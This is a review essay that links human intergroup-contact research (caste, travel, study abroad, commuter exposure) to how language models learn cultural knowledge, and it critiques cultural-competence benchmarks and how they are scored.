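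People must also know which group their partner belongs to, which is not always obvious. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Uncertainty*, paired high-caste and low-caste men in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh for a day of data entry. Surnames there often reveal caste, and when the researchers introduced the men by full name, 97% correctly identified their partner's caste category. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower when the researchers used only first names, and 22 points lower when they also told the men not to disclose their caste. A man who guesses wrongly may attribute what he learns to the wrong group.

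Hiding caste also made the partners less close. Men in both concealment groups sent each other about 15% less money in a trust game and felt less able to show their true selves. Psychologists who want people to stay aware of group boundaries during contact could cite this result, but the experiment did not test whether anyone's view of the other caste became more accurate.

Finally, the formula describes someone who starts without an opinion and weighs every observation equally, whereas real participants arrive with stereotypes. Lowe, who also worked on the factory experiment, suggests that people may need many counterexamples before they give up a negative stereotype. This is a separate reason to expect breadth to help, because it depends on how people interpret what they see. Under the formula, breadth would help even someone who interpreted everything perfectly.

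The arithmetic therefore applies to any learner that estimates an average from examples, including a program that learns from text, but the findings about friendship and loans don't generalize in this way.

### Living and studying abroad

Research on living abroad also distinguishes breadth from depth, but there breadth means the number of foreign countries a person has been to, and depth means the time spent abroad. Someone who visits ten countries in ten weeks counts as having broad experience, even if they spoke only to a few hotel receptionists in each. The findings therefore offer little evidence about how many people one should meet within a single culture.

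Breadth of travel seems to matter more than time spent travelling for generalised trust, meaning trust in people in general. *Does Travel Broaden the Mind?* (Cao, Galinsky and Maddux, 2013) reports in its first study that participants who had travelled to more countries were more trusting in a game with money, while their total time spent travelling made no difference. This is only a correlation, and trusting people may be more willing to visit unfamiliar places.

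Two of their other studies were experiments, but neither involved sending anyone abroad. The researchers randomly assigned participants to think about either the breadth or the depth of their past foreign experiences, and those who thought about breadth expressed more trust. This shows that what people have in mind when they answer affects the trust they express, but the journeys could have a different effect. A further study followed travellers over time and found that trust rose after broad travel. Fixed differences between people therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although the travellers chose their own trips. The last study found that trust increased when people focused on how the countries differed, but not when they focused on similarities.

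Success in a trust game depends on whether the other player deserves trust, so more trust does not necessarily mean better judgement. Broad experience may also have drawbacks. In *The dark side of going abroad*, Lu, Quoidbach and colleagues link experience in many countries to more immoral behaviour, such as cheating. They argue that people who encounter many moral codes may come to see moral rules as relative. If they are right, people can learn that norms vary without learning to respect any particular set of them.

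Depth seems to matter more for self-knowledge. In *The shortest path to oneself leads around the world*, Adam, Obodaru and colleagues (2018) studied self-concept clarity, which is how clear and consistent a person's idea of themselves is. People who had lived abroad for longer had greater clarity, but people who had lived in more countries did not. Adam and colleagues attribute this to reflection. Someone surrounded by different customs has reason to ask whether they really hold the values they grew up with, and that reflection takes time.

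Here too, the comparison of depth with breadth is correlational, since nobody can randomly assign people to spend five years in one country or one year in each of five. People who already have a clear idea of who they are might find it easier to stay in one country. Self-knowledge is also at most one part of intercultural competence as Deardorff describes it.

In *The Georgetown Consortium Project* (2009), Vande Berg, Connor-Linton and Paige tested more directly whether time abroad improves how people deal with cultural differences. They followed almost 1,300 American students, most of whom were on one of 61 programmes abroad, while a comparison group stayed at home. The students completed the Intercultural Development Inventory before and after, a questionnaire that places people on a scale from judging everything by the standards of their own culture to being able to shift between cultural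 perspectives.

On average, the students who went abroad made only small gains. Those with a mentor on site who regularly helped them make sense of their experiences improved more. A student who finds shop assistants in Paris unfriendly might conclude that the French are rude. A mentor can explain that customers are expected to say "bonjour" before asking for anything, and that the student hasn't been doing so.

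The study suggests that many students learn little from a foreign culture without guidance, but it doesn't prove that mentoring caused the larger gains. Students were not randomly assigned to programmes, so those who wanted to learn about the culture may have chosen ones that offered mentoring. The questionnaire also relies on what students say about themselves and doesn't test whether they could predict how a French shop assistant would react.

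### Exposure without interaction

Some research treats seeing foreigners and dealing with them as the same kind of experience. *Multicultural Experiences*, a review of the field by Maddux, Lu and colleagues (2021), defines these experiences as "exposure to or interactions with" elements or members of another culture. The difference between exposure and interaction can matter a great deal, because exposure alone sometimes makes attitudes worse.

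The political scientist Ryan Enos demonstrated this on railway platforms in the suburbs of Boston. In *Causal effect of intergroup contact on exclusionary attitudes* (2014), Enos chose stations in mostly white communities and randomly selected some of the commuter trains that stopped there. Pairs of Spanish speakers waited for those trains each day for up to two weeks, talking to each other as any other passengers might. Enos did not instruct them to approach anyone. Commuters answered questions about immigration before and afterwards, without knowing the Spanish speakers were part of an experiment.

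Commuters who had shared a platform with the Spanish speakers became less favourable to immigration than those who had not. For example, they became less willing to let more immigrants into the country. The reaction seemed weaker after ten days than after three, perhaps because people were getting used to the newcomers, but the experiment was too small to settle this.

The encounters lacked nearly everything that makes contact informative. The commuters saw the same people repeatedly and didn't talk to them, so they gained neither breadth nor depth. The two groups had no common task and no reason to cooperate. The commuters could observe that Spanish speakers had started using their station, and some may have taken this as a sign that the neighbourhood was changing. That reaction depends on having a stake in who lives nearby, so it is poor evidence about language models, even though they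 too learn from people without meeting them.

Lasting proximity can have the opposite effect. *Intergroup Contact and its Effects on Discriminatory Attitudes* (2021) examined a slum relocation scheme in the Indian city of Pune that assigned families to flats at random, so the number of neighbours they had from other castes varied by chance. Among 692 adults, having neighbours from other castes increased trust. Neighbours share stairs and water pumps for years and can hardly avoid dealing with one another, so the study can't separate the effect of living close together from that of the conversations that follow.

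## Which conditions of good contact can a model trained on text meet?

A language model cannot literally meet Allport's conditions, but most of them resemble some feature of its training. The best-supported resemblance is between sustained engagement and varied repetition, since models use a fact much more reliably when their training text contains it in many different forms. Developers could measure or change the features that resemble the other conditions, but there is little evidence yet that changing them would help.

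| Condition in people | Nearest counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Equal status | Members of a culture write the text about it, rather than outsiders |
| Cooperation and common goals | Members of the culture correct the model's answers, rather than only supplying text |
| Support from authorities | Training rewards culturally accurate answers |
| Sustained engagement | Facts about the culture recur in varied wording |

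### Equal status and who writes about whom

Some cultures describe themselves less than others on Wikipedia, a common source of pretraining text. In *Barriers to the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information*, Sen, Ford and colleagues (2015) used internet addresses to estimate which countries editors were in, based on three months of edits to articles about places. They also traced where the web pages cited in 79 language editions came from. The shares of local editors and local sources were particularly low in Africa and the Middle East. Articles about a place were rarely written by people living there if few of them spoke the article's language. Adding more German text about Kenya to a model's training data would therefore probably add mostly outsiders' descriptions.

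*Not at Home on the Range* (2019) found that within countries, too, rural places have less locally written content per person than cities. It also confirmed that local editors tend to do better work.

These studies measure where editors are, which is only a rough guide to whether they belong to the culture. They count a British expatriate in Nairobi as local, but not a Kenyan student in London. Sen and colleagues analysed edits from 2014. Articles about towns and landmarks also contain little about manners.

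Models' own writing has a similar imbalance. Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, asked five models to write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in one of ten cultures. Another model judged whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider. In scripts set in the United States, the reporter came across as an insider more than 88% of the time on average. In scripts set in Papua New Guinea, the reporter came across as an outsider 73 to 94% of the time, depending on the model. Distinctive words in the American scripts included "inclusion" and "individualism", while those in the Chinese scripts included "piety" and "lantern".

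Wan and colleagues suspect that the models saw too little text about other cultures, but they did not test this by changing the training data. Text by insiders is not necessarily better for every purpose, because people seldom write down what their readers already know. The writer of a guidebook for foreigners has reason to explain that customers in France greet a shop assistant before asking for anything, but a French novelist does not.

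The comparison with equal status is also loose, because Allport's condition concerns the relative status of two groups when they meet, and a model has no rank of its own. A culture's members could also write all the text about it and still contribute only a tiny share of the training data.

### Cooperation and correction

People who work together find out when they have misunderstood each other, but someone who writes a blog post about Iranian manners never finds out what a model learned from it. The nearest thing to cooperation would be for Iranians to read the model's answers and correct them, much as mentors in the study-abroad research helped students see what they had misunderstood.

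Pretraining constantly corrects the model, but only on its predictions of existing text. If the model later advises a visitor to accept an Iranian taxi driver's offer of a free ride, pretraining cannot correct that mistake.

An AI critic is a less expensive substitute for human correction. Wan and colleagues had one model criticise the interview scripts using written fairness guidelines and another revise them. On average, this reduced the gap between the American scripts and the rest by about 63%. However, no members of the nine other cultures corrected the scripts, and the score measured only whether the reporter sounded like an insider. A reporter can sound like an insider in Zambia and still get Zambian customs wrong, so the revised scripts could be more fluent without being more accurate. Projects in which communities write training data come closer to cooperation.

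Common goals are harder to find in training. Team-mates in a cricket league all want to win. A person who corrects a model may want it to describe her culture accurately, but training may reward the model for something else.

### Support from authority and what training rewards

Pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting ignorant and accurate sentences about taarof, as long as they appear in the training text. Developers can reward accuracy more directly in post-training, but only if they can score it.

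Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes two kinds of reward. For some tasks, the reward depends on whether a program can verify the answer. For more open-ended tasks, the model evaluates its own outputs against a set of criteria. Replying to the taxi driver is an open-ended task, and a model that misunderstands taarof would probably misjudge its own replies too. Using the automatic politeness checker from the taarof study as the reward would often reinforce the wrong behaviour.

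A training reward also has a more direct effect than human authority. An officer can order recruits to share a room but can't make them like each other. Training changes a model's answers whether or not anything else about the model changes. This makes rewards powerful when they measure the right thing, but it also makes better answers on the rewarded task weak evidence of better understanding.

### Sustained engagement and varied repetition

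People learn a friend's habits by seeing them in many situations. The counterpart for a model is training on the same fact in different sentences and contexts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* how much this can matter, using facts that no model could have learned beforehand.

They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of all of them, then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of them. They tested the models on questions about the other half. The models had never seen questions about these people, so they had to retrieve the answers from the biographies.

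Models that had read one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of questions about those facts correctly. Varying the text solved the problem, whereas using a larger model and repeating the same biographies more than a thousand times did not.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
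| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed version of each biography, the classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until just before it was mentioned. The model had learned something like "whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT works at Meta" rather than linking the employer to the person's name, so a question containing only the name didn't supply the necessary cues. When the model had been trained on varied versions, the classifier could read all six facts almost as soon as the name had appeared.

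Similarly, if the taboo on green hats appeared only in near-identical lists of gifts to avoid in China, a model might learn to complete the list but fail to recall the taboo when a user asks for help choosing a hat. Varied text is one remedy, and mixing questions into pretraining is another. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

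Text about well-documented people also helped the model learn about poorly documented ones. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about those people had not changed. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect. By analogy, plentiful material on French table manners might help a model use a single description of Tu table manners, if the two were written in a similar way. But every invented biography covers the same six facts, and customs don't match up so neatly across cultures, so a custom with no close equivalent elsewhere, such as taarof, seems least likely to benefit.

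Later work supports the main result, though the effect can be smaller in a realistic setting. The Kimi Team tested an early version of K2 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Training ten times on the original Wikipedia text gave 23.8% accuracy, and training once on each of ten rephrasings gave 28.9%. Training ten times on a single rephrasing gave 27.4%, so a single rewrite accounted for 3.6 points of the gain and using ten versions added only 1.5. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that a large model has already seen many of the facts elsewhere in different wording.

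O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found larger effects when they fine-tuned newer models on invented facts. One fact was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. A model that had only seen this statement repeated could often state it, but did much worse on questions that required using it, such as whether a zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. The share of answers containing the relevant fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. With 24 varied examples of each fact, the gap was three or four points.

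Varied examples also helped the model retain what it had learned before. After learning 20 facts one at a time, the model correctly answered 46% of questions about the earlier facts if all the training had used varied examples, and 1% if it had used repeated statements. In a further experiment, retention depended on the variety of the later training, while how the model had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. A developer who teaches a model about one culture could therefore damage that knowledge by later training the model on repeated statements about something else.

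Even large commercial models have difficulty recalling facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it, and tested recall by asking about the fact without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. They had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. If this also holds for customs, a model may contain far more about a small culture than its answers suggest.

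Repetition sometimes works better than variety. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, when models were fine-tuned on long worked solutions for the same number of training steps, repeating 200 examples many times improved reasoning more than going through a larger set once. Learning to reason may therefore benefit from repetition more than learning facts does, and cultural competence probably requires both reasoning and factual knowledge.

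Unlike sustained engagement with a friend, rewording a text adds no new information. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model rewrite important texts, and point out that it doesn't need to know the facts in them. The rewrites make existing information easier to retrieve, but ten rewordings of one traveller's account still contain only that traveller's opinions.

### What has no counterpart

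A model has no group of its own to defend. Its writing may lean towards an American point of view, but it has no neighbourhood, job or standing among friends that Kenyan text in its training data could threaten. This removes one obstacle to learning that contact between people has to overcome.

It also removes some of the ways in which contact is thought to work. One of Pettigrew's processes, taking a fresh look at one's own group, requires belonging to a group. Another, changed behaviour, works in people because their actions conflict with their feelings. As Lowe explains the theory, someone who cooperates with a group they dislike may resolve the conflict by disliking the group less. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that any such conflict occurs in the model.

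The same caution applies to emotional ties. Friendship and reduced anxiety are central to explanations of how contact works. A model can write convincingly about both, but it learned to do so from people's writing, so its words are not good evidence that it feels friendship or becomes less anxious.

### Is reading a form of contact?

People can change how they treat a group without meeting its members. Siddique, Vlassopoulos and Zenou (2026), in *Leveraging Virtual Contact and Social Networks to Foster Interethnic Harmony*, tested this in 121 villages in Bangladesh, where a Bengali majority lives alongside the Santals, an Indigenous minority. They chose film partly because meetings between groups of such unequal status might make people anxious and provoke a backlash. Bengalis watched a film at home on a tablet. In some villages it was a documentary about Santal culture, hardships and achievements,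 narrated by Santals, and in others it was an unrelated film.

About 82% of those who saw the documentary learned something new about the Santals. Three months later, their trust in Santals was 12 to 22% higher than in the control group. Some measures of generosity rose too, but less consistently. In villages where the researchers also showed the documentary to especially well-connected residents, the other viewers gave Santals 14.7% more in a game with money. In villages where they did not, the increase was 6.4% and could have been due to chance. Negative stereotypes did not change significantly, and viewers reported no more Santal friends than before.

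The factory experiment in India had the opposite result. Meeting many partners corrected workers' beliefs but did not change how they treated people of the other religion. The film's effect on behaviour probably depended on emotion. Software that analysed photographs of the viewers' faces detected more sadness among those who saw the documentary, which Siddique and colleagues interpret as a sign of empathy. There is no evidence that a model responds to text in this way. Like the viewers, a model receives new information, but in Bangladesh that information did not correct stereotypes.

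Siddique and colleagues suggest that storytelling may change feelings more easily than beliefs, or that one film is too little to overcome views held for generations. A model has no loyalty to its earlier beliefs, but all the other text it was trained on still limits the effect of a small amount of new text.

The larger effects of online contact in Lowe's review don't show that reading is enough, because participants wrote to someone who replied. In one of these experiments, by Rossiter and Carlson, some Americans discussed the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party, while a control group wrote an essay about it alone. Three days later, those who had talked to an opponent were 0.36 SD less hostile to the other party than the control group. The difference could come from the exchange itself or just from reading an opponent's views. A third group that read other people's conversations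 would help separate these explanations, and its experience would be the closest to pretraining.

### A direct test of the contact hypothesis on models

*Breaking Bias, Building Bridges* (Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) applied the contact hypothesis to language models by describing contact in the prompt. In a typical prompt, a user asks whether to collaborate with deaf students on a project. In the positive version, the user first says that they have always been in the same class as deaf students and admire their dedication. In the negative version, the user says they find deaf students distracting. The researchers varied the group, the setting and the condition of contact, and required the model to choose one of two answers. They counted an answer as biased if it rejected the group, such as "no" to collaborating or "yes" to avoiding.

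The results for yes-or-no questions resembled those the hypothesis predicts for people. The table gives the percentage of biased answers.

| Model | No contact | Positive contact | Negative contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu | 10.0 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| NousHermes | 32.4 | 17.5 | 42.8 |

Raj and colleagues conclude that the models' responses are consistent with the contact hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that the models took the user's opinion into account. A user who says certain classmates are distracting has given a reason not to work with them, so answering "no" may be ordinary advice. The contact also exists only in the prompt, so it has no effect on the model's next conversation.

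The pattern did not hold for the other types of question, which asked whether the user was likely or unlikely to do something, or mostly or rarely did it. On these questions, 45 to 50% of answers counted as biased, whatever contact the prompt described. Half the prompts concern a friendly action and half a rejecting one, so a model that always chose the same word would score 50%. These questions may have measured little more than a preference for one of the words.

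The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on prompts paired with the unbiased answer, which was the same whether the described contact was good, bad or absent. Biased answers to similar prompts almost disappeared. In one test on settings left out of the training, they fell from 46.7% to 0.1%.

The change carried over less well to other types of question. After the model was trained on yes-or-no questions, its share of biased answers to "mostly or rarely" questions fell from 47% to 18% when the prompt described no contact, but stayed at about 50% when the prompt described positive contact. If the model had learned from descriptions of good contact, it should have improved on the prompts that described positive contact.

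Raj and colleagues also used BBQ, a separate test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts. Accuracy rose from 36% to between 39% and 44%, depending on the training set. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. So training helped somewhat beyond its own format, although accuracy on disability questions fell slightly with all eight training sets.

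The model could have produced these results without learning anything from contact. It could have learned to say "yes" to friendly actions and "no" to rejecting ones, which would produce most of the improvement on similar prompts. To test for an effect of contact, researchers could fine-tune a second model on the same questions and answers without the descriptions of contact and compare the two. Raj and colleagues instead mixed prompts with and without contact in their training data. For a stricter test, researchers could train a model only on accounts of people getting on well, with no questions or answers, and see whether its advice changed. Even then, advising someone to work with deaf students would not show that the model knew anything about deaf culture.

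## What do tests of cultural competence measure?

Most tests of cultural competence measure whether a model can recognise the right answer to a direct question about a culture, which leading models now do well. Models do much worse when they have to judge each possible answer separately or explain a custom in their own words. Part of that drop comes from how researchers score the harder formats, so its size doesn't reliably measure how much understanding the models lack.

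### Four kinds of test

Researchers mainly ask models about facts, survey opinions, norms in particular situations, or stereotypes.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of facts about daily life. Native speakers supplied its 500 questions, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each of 16 countries and regions answered each question. In the open-answer version, a model gets a point if its answer matches any given by the people from the country or region in question.

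*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,696 multiple-choice questions, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). OpenAI's 2024 model o1 chose the right option 89.6% of the time, while people scored 92.4%. But a simple program scored 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing, without reading the questions. It picked the option most similar in meaning to the country's name. Chiu and colleagues therefore also had models judge each option true or false, and counted a question as correct only if all four judgements were right. On this version, o1 scored 61.4%.

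Opinion tests use questions from surveys of people. In 2023, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. In the World Values Survey, for example, people rate how important religion is in their lives, from "very important" to "not at all important". No answer is right for everyone, so these tests measure cultural alignment.

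*NormAd* (2024) tests models on social norms using short scenes of everyday etiquette from 75 countries. The model must judge whether the behaviour in each scene is acceptable. Some prompts name only the country, while others state the relevant rule and test whether the model can apply it. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the best models of 2024 scored below 82% when given the rule, compared with over 95% for people.

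*MCEval* (Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) tests whether a model responds to the culturally relevant detail of a scene. In one item, a Japanese guest gives a Chinese friend a clock for their birthday, and the model has to say whether this respects the friend's traditions. It does not, because clocks are considered unlucky presents in China. Replacing the clock with a box of tea should change the model's answer, but replacing the Japanese guest with an American should not. A model that objects to every present would fail the version with tea.

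In tests of two models in July 2025, scores on the original and altered questions mostly differed by 10 to 30%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that models had seen existing test material during training. But the researchers had generated the original questions too, so the altered versions may simply have been harder.

The best-known test of stereotypes is *BBQ* (2021), which has 58,492 examples. In an item quoted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a 72-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while their grandson asks for one at the front. The model has to say who was hearing impaired. The quoted text doesn't indicate which of them was, so the right answer is "not enough information", although *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* lists the grandson as the answer. Other versions of BBQ's questions supply the missing facts, so a model can't succeed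 by always declining to answer.

The table compares these tests with the four signs of understanding: predicting new cases, using knowledge unprompted, rejecting false claims, and recognising variation within a group.

| Kind of test | What it can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Recall of customs; rejection of false answers, if the model judges each one separately; some variation, if several answers count | Unprompted use; application to new cases |
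| Survey opinions | Variation, if researchers compare the full spread of answers | Unprompted use; behaviour in a situation; rejection of false claims |
| Norms in situations | Prediction of new cases, if the scenes are really new | Unprompted use; variation, if only one answer counts |
| Stereotypes | Whether a model attributes a trait to someone without evidence | Knowledge of the culture's customs |

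None of the four checks unprompted use, because every question makes clear what it is about.

Tests rarely cover variation within a culture either, and models did badly on one that did. Some *CulturalBench* questions have several right answers. For example, a model asked which utensils Chinese people usually use should accept both chopsticks and spoons. When models judged each option separately, they averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on those with several. For people, the gap was only 6.1 percentage points. Only 142 of the 1,696 questions have several right answers, so the sample is small.

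### Choosing, judging and advising

*CultureForest*, published in June 2026, contains 5,378 items from 53 countries and regions, each in three versions. In one item, a young Afghan man wants to greet his female cousin at an engagement party in Kabul. Three norms apply. He should not touch people with his left hand, be physically affectionate with a woman in front of people he hardly knows, or wink at a woman. In each of the three wrong options, he breaks exactly one norm by offering his left hand, touching her shoulder or winking. In the correct option, he places his right hand over his chest and greets her with a smile.

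In the easy version, a model chooses the best of the four options. In the medium version, it judges each option separately and scores only if all four judgements are right. In the hard version, it gets no options and has to say what the man should do.

| Model | Chose the best option | Judged all four correctly | Open answer (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 53% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 51% | 57 |
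| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 52% | 56 |
| OpenAI o3 | 92% | 51% | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 25% | 51 |

GPT-5.2's fall from 92% to 53% looks dramatic, but much of it is due to the scoring. Suppose that a model judges each option correctly with probability *a*, and that its mistakes are independent. The probability that it gets all four right is then

*a⁴*

For this to equal 0.53, *a* must be about 0.85, so GPT-5.2 could have judged about 85% of the individual options correctly. If its mistakes clustered in the same questions, the figure would be lower. It can't be higher than 88%, which is what the model would get if it made exactly one mistake in every question it failed.

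Apart from the scoring, the medium version is also harder because a model judges each option separately, so it has to decide that a friendly hand on the shoulder is unacceptable without seeing a better greeting. When choosing the best option, it only has to find the correct greeting more suitable than the other three. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly better than GPT-5.2 at choosing, but its judging score was less than half of GPT-5.2's and corresponds to about 71% accuracy per option. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, scored 0.5%, while coin tosses would score 6.25%, so it must have had a consistent tendency that produced wrong answers. For example, a model that approved every option would always score zero.

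The open-answer score uses a different scale. For each norm, an answer gains one point if it follows the norm, loses one if it breaks it, and loses half a point if it doesn't clearly do either. Norms that people may sometimes break count for half as much as strict ones. On this scale, GPT-5.2's 51 is about three-quarters of the way from the worst possible score to the best, so it is not comparable to its 53% on the medium version.

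GPT-5.2's answers followed strict norms 66% of the time, broke them 0.5% of the time, and were neutral 33.5% of the time. On a scale of −100 to 100, its score for these norms is therefore

*66 − 0.5 × 33.5 − 0.5 ≈ 49*

The model lost about 50 points from a perfect score for neutral answers and only one for violations. All the leading models broke norms less than 1% of the time.

The researchers interpret the neutral answers as excessive caution. Some may be, but the category also includes answers that don't mention a norm. Someone who advises the man to put his hand on his chest has no reason to add that he shouldn't wink, yet the advice could lose points for that omission, even though the cousin would never notice it.

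The violation rate is also uncertain because a small language model marked the answers. It agreed with human labels on only 81 to 86% of answers from models it had not been trained on. With that many mistakes, it can't reliably distinguish a violation rate of 0.5% from one of 2 or 3%.

To separate knowing norms from reasoning with them, the researchers showed each model every norm together with its opposite, and counted the norm as known if the model accepted it and rejected the opposite. Leading models did better on questions when they knew at least two of the three norms. But GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy on the medium version, even though it knew the fewest norms of the leading models. Knowing the norms made almost no difference for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models but clearly helped the larger ones.

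The researchers also put the three norms in the prompt. Scores improved, but the leading models gained similar amounts and still made mistakes, so the researchers conclude that the main difficulty is using knowledge. The experiment supports this, because not knowing the norms can't explain mistakes made when the prompt states them. The comparison of known and unknown norms is weaker evidence, since widely known norms may also occur in easier questions. GPT-5.2's result might even mean that common sense is enough for many of the questions.

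Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower on all three versions with its reasoning mode on, for example 49% instead of 53% on the medium version.

*CultureForest* takes its norms for the 53 places from a reference work, the Cultural Atlas, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of that work. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and three people checked whether the options followed or broke the norms as intended. All three agreed in 98% of cases, but the researchers had told them to rely on the written norm rather than their own knowledge. Their agreement therefore shows that the questions match the Cultural Atlas, but it doesn't show whether Afghans, for example, would give the same answers.

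### Recognising a custom and explaining it

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger gap between choosing an answer and producing one. The researchers used community sources to write 296 questions about Igbo culture in southern Nigeria, and had native speakers check them. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Models got each question twice, once as multiple choice and once with no options, where they had to explain the answer in two to four sentences. A native speaker marked the explanations for 59 of the questions.

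| Model | Right option chosen | Explanation fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 2.3% |

For each of the other six models, at most 4.5% of explanations were fully correct. Four of the eight models, including GPT-4o mini, showed surface fluency. Their average scores were 1.74 to 2 out of 2 for language, but about 0.1 out of 2 for cultural accuracy.

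Uzor and colleagues argue that multiple choice let the models pass by matching patterns. One of their questions shows how this could happen. It asks about a proverb on sharing things first in the extended family and then in the nuclear family. One wrong option is that people must divide resources into equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who knew nothing about the Igbo could rule this out because it sounds nothing like a proverb. Changing the order of the options also significantly lowered the scores of four models, although knowledge of a custom shouldn't depend on whether the answer is A or C.

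The true gap may be smaller than the table suggests. Only one person marked the explanations, so nobody knows how strict that marker was. The marker also gave each answer the same mark for accuracy as for richness of detail, which suggests the two scales measured the same thing. The two models in the table were several generations old by October 2026.

The study also tried to test variation within Igbo culture by telling models to answer as people from two states, Imo and Ebonyi. Scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But the correct option was the same for both states, so the scores don't measure whether models can distinguish between the two states' cultures.

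*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, December 2025) tests whether models can connect ideas from different cultures. Its SAGE benchmark has 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish about 210 concepts. Some concepts have no real equivalent in the other language. For example, the Chinese *yuan*, a fated bond between people, is not the same as the Spanish *destino*. The questions describe a situation, such as a food festival, without naming the concept, so a model has to work out which concept matters.

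GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.41 in Chinese and 0.40 in Spanish out of 1. Scores rose when the prompt included a one-sentence definition of the concept, and usually rose further with a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ. Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. The results don't establish this, because the explanation may have supplied knowledge the models lacked. *CultureForest* handles the problem better by testing knowledge of each norm separately.

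The lowest SAGE scores are hard to interpret. One small model scored 0.04 in Chinese, although a fifth of the questions are true or false and guessing on those alone should earn about 0.10. The model probably often failed to answer in the required form, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong.

### Grading open answers

Open questions are more informative than multiple choice, but someone has to mark the answers. Abdoli and colleagues had native speakers mark answers to 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, about half on culture and half on language. Answers gained points for required content and lost points for errors, so the total could be negative. The table gives three 2026 models' average scores on the cultural questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

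| Model | Egyptian culture | Iraqi culture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 17% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 64% | −23% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 19% | −9% |

One question was what Iraqis call their 25,000- and 10,000-dinar notes. People name them after their colours, red and green. Muse Spark gave neither name, offered several wrong ones and attributed the custom to inflation after 2003. It scored −70%. In a multiple-choice test, it would only have lost the point, or its lack of knowledge would have gone unnoticed if it guessed correctly.

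These scores don't show that the models know Egypt better than Iraq, because the Egyptian markers were more lenient. Only one person marked each answer. The researchers also dropped or revised any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial, so the scores exaggerate how often models would fail in ordinary use.

Human marking is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. Abdoli and colleagues tested five models as markers. GPT-5.4 came closest to the native speakers, but its scores differed from theirs by an average of 10 percentage points. The other four gave scores that were too high overall, and all five marked culture less accurately than language. The task was also easier than usual, because the models received a list that included the errors the native speaker had found in each answer. Without such a list, a model would have to spot errors such as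 an invented Iraqi word by itself.

Similarly, in the Igbo study, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave exactly the same marks for language as the native speaker 91% of the time, but its marks for cultural accuracy agreed poorly with the speaker's and were much too generous. An automatic marker that has the same knowledge gaps as the model it is marking will tend to reward surface fluency.

### Do survey answers reveal a model's values?

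Opinion tests have a different weakness, because a model's answers can depend on how researchers present the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its text, neither of which changes the meaning of the question.

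The effects were often larger than the typical difference between countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of the 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model's average shifts by about 0.11 if a third of its answers move one step in the same direction. The order of the options could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble.

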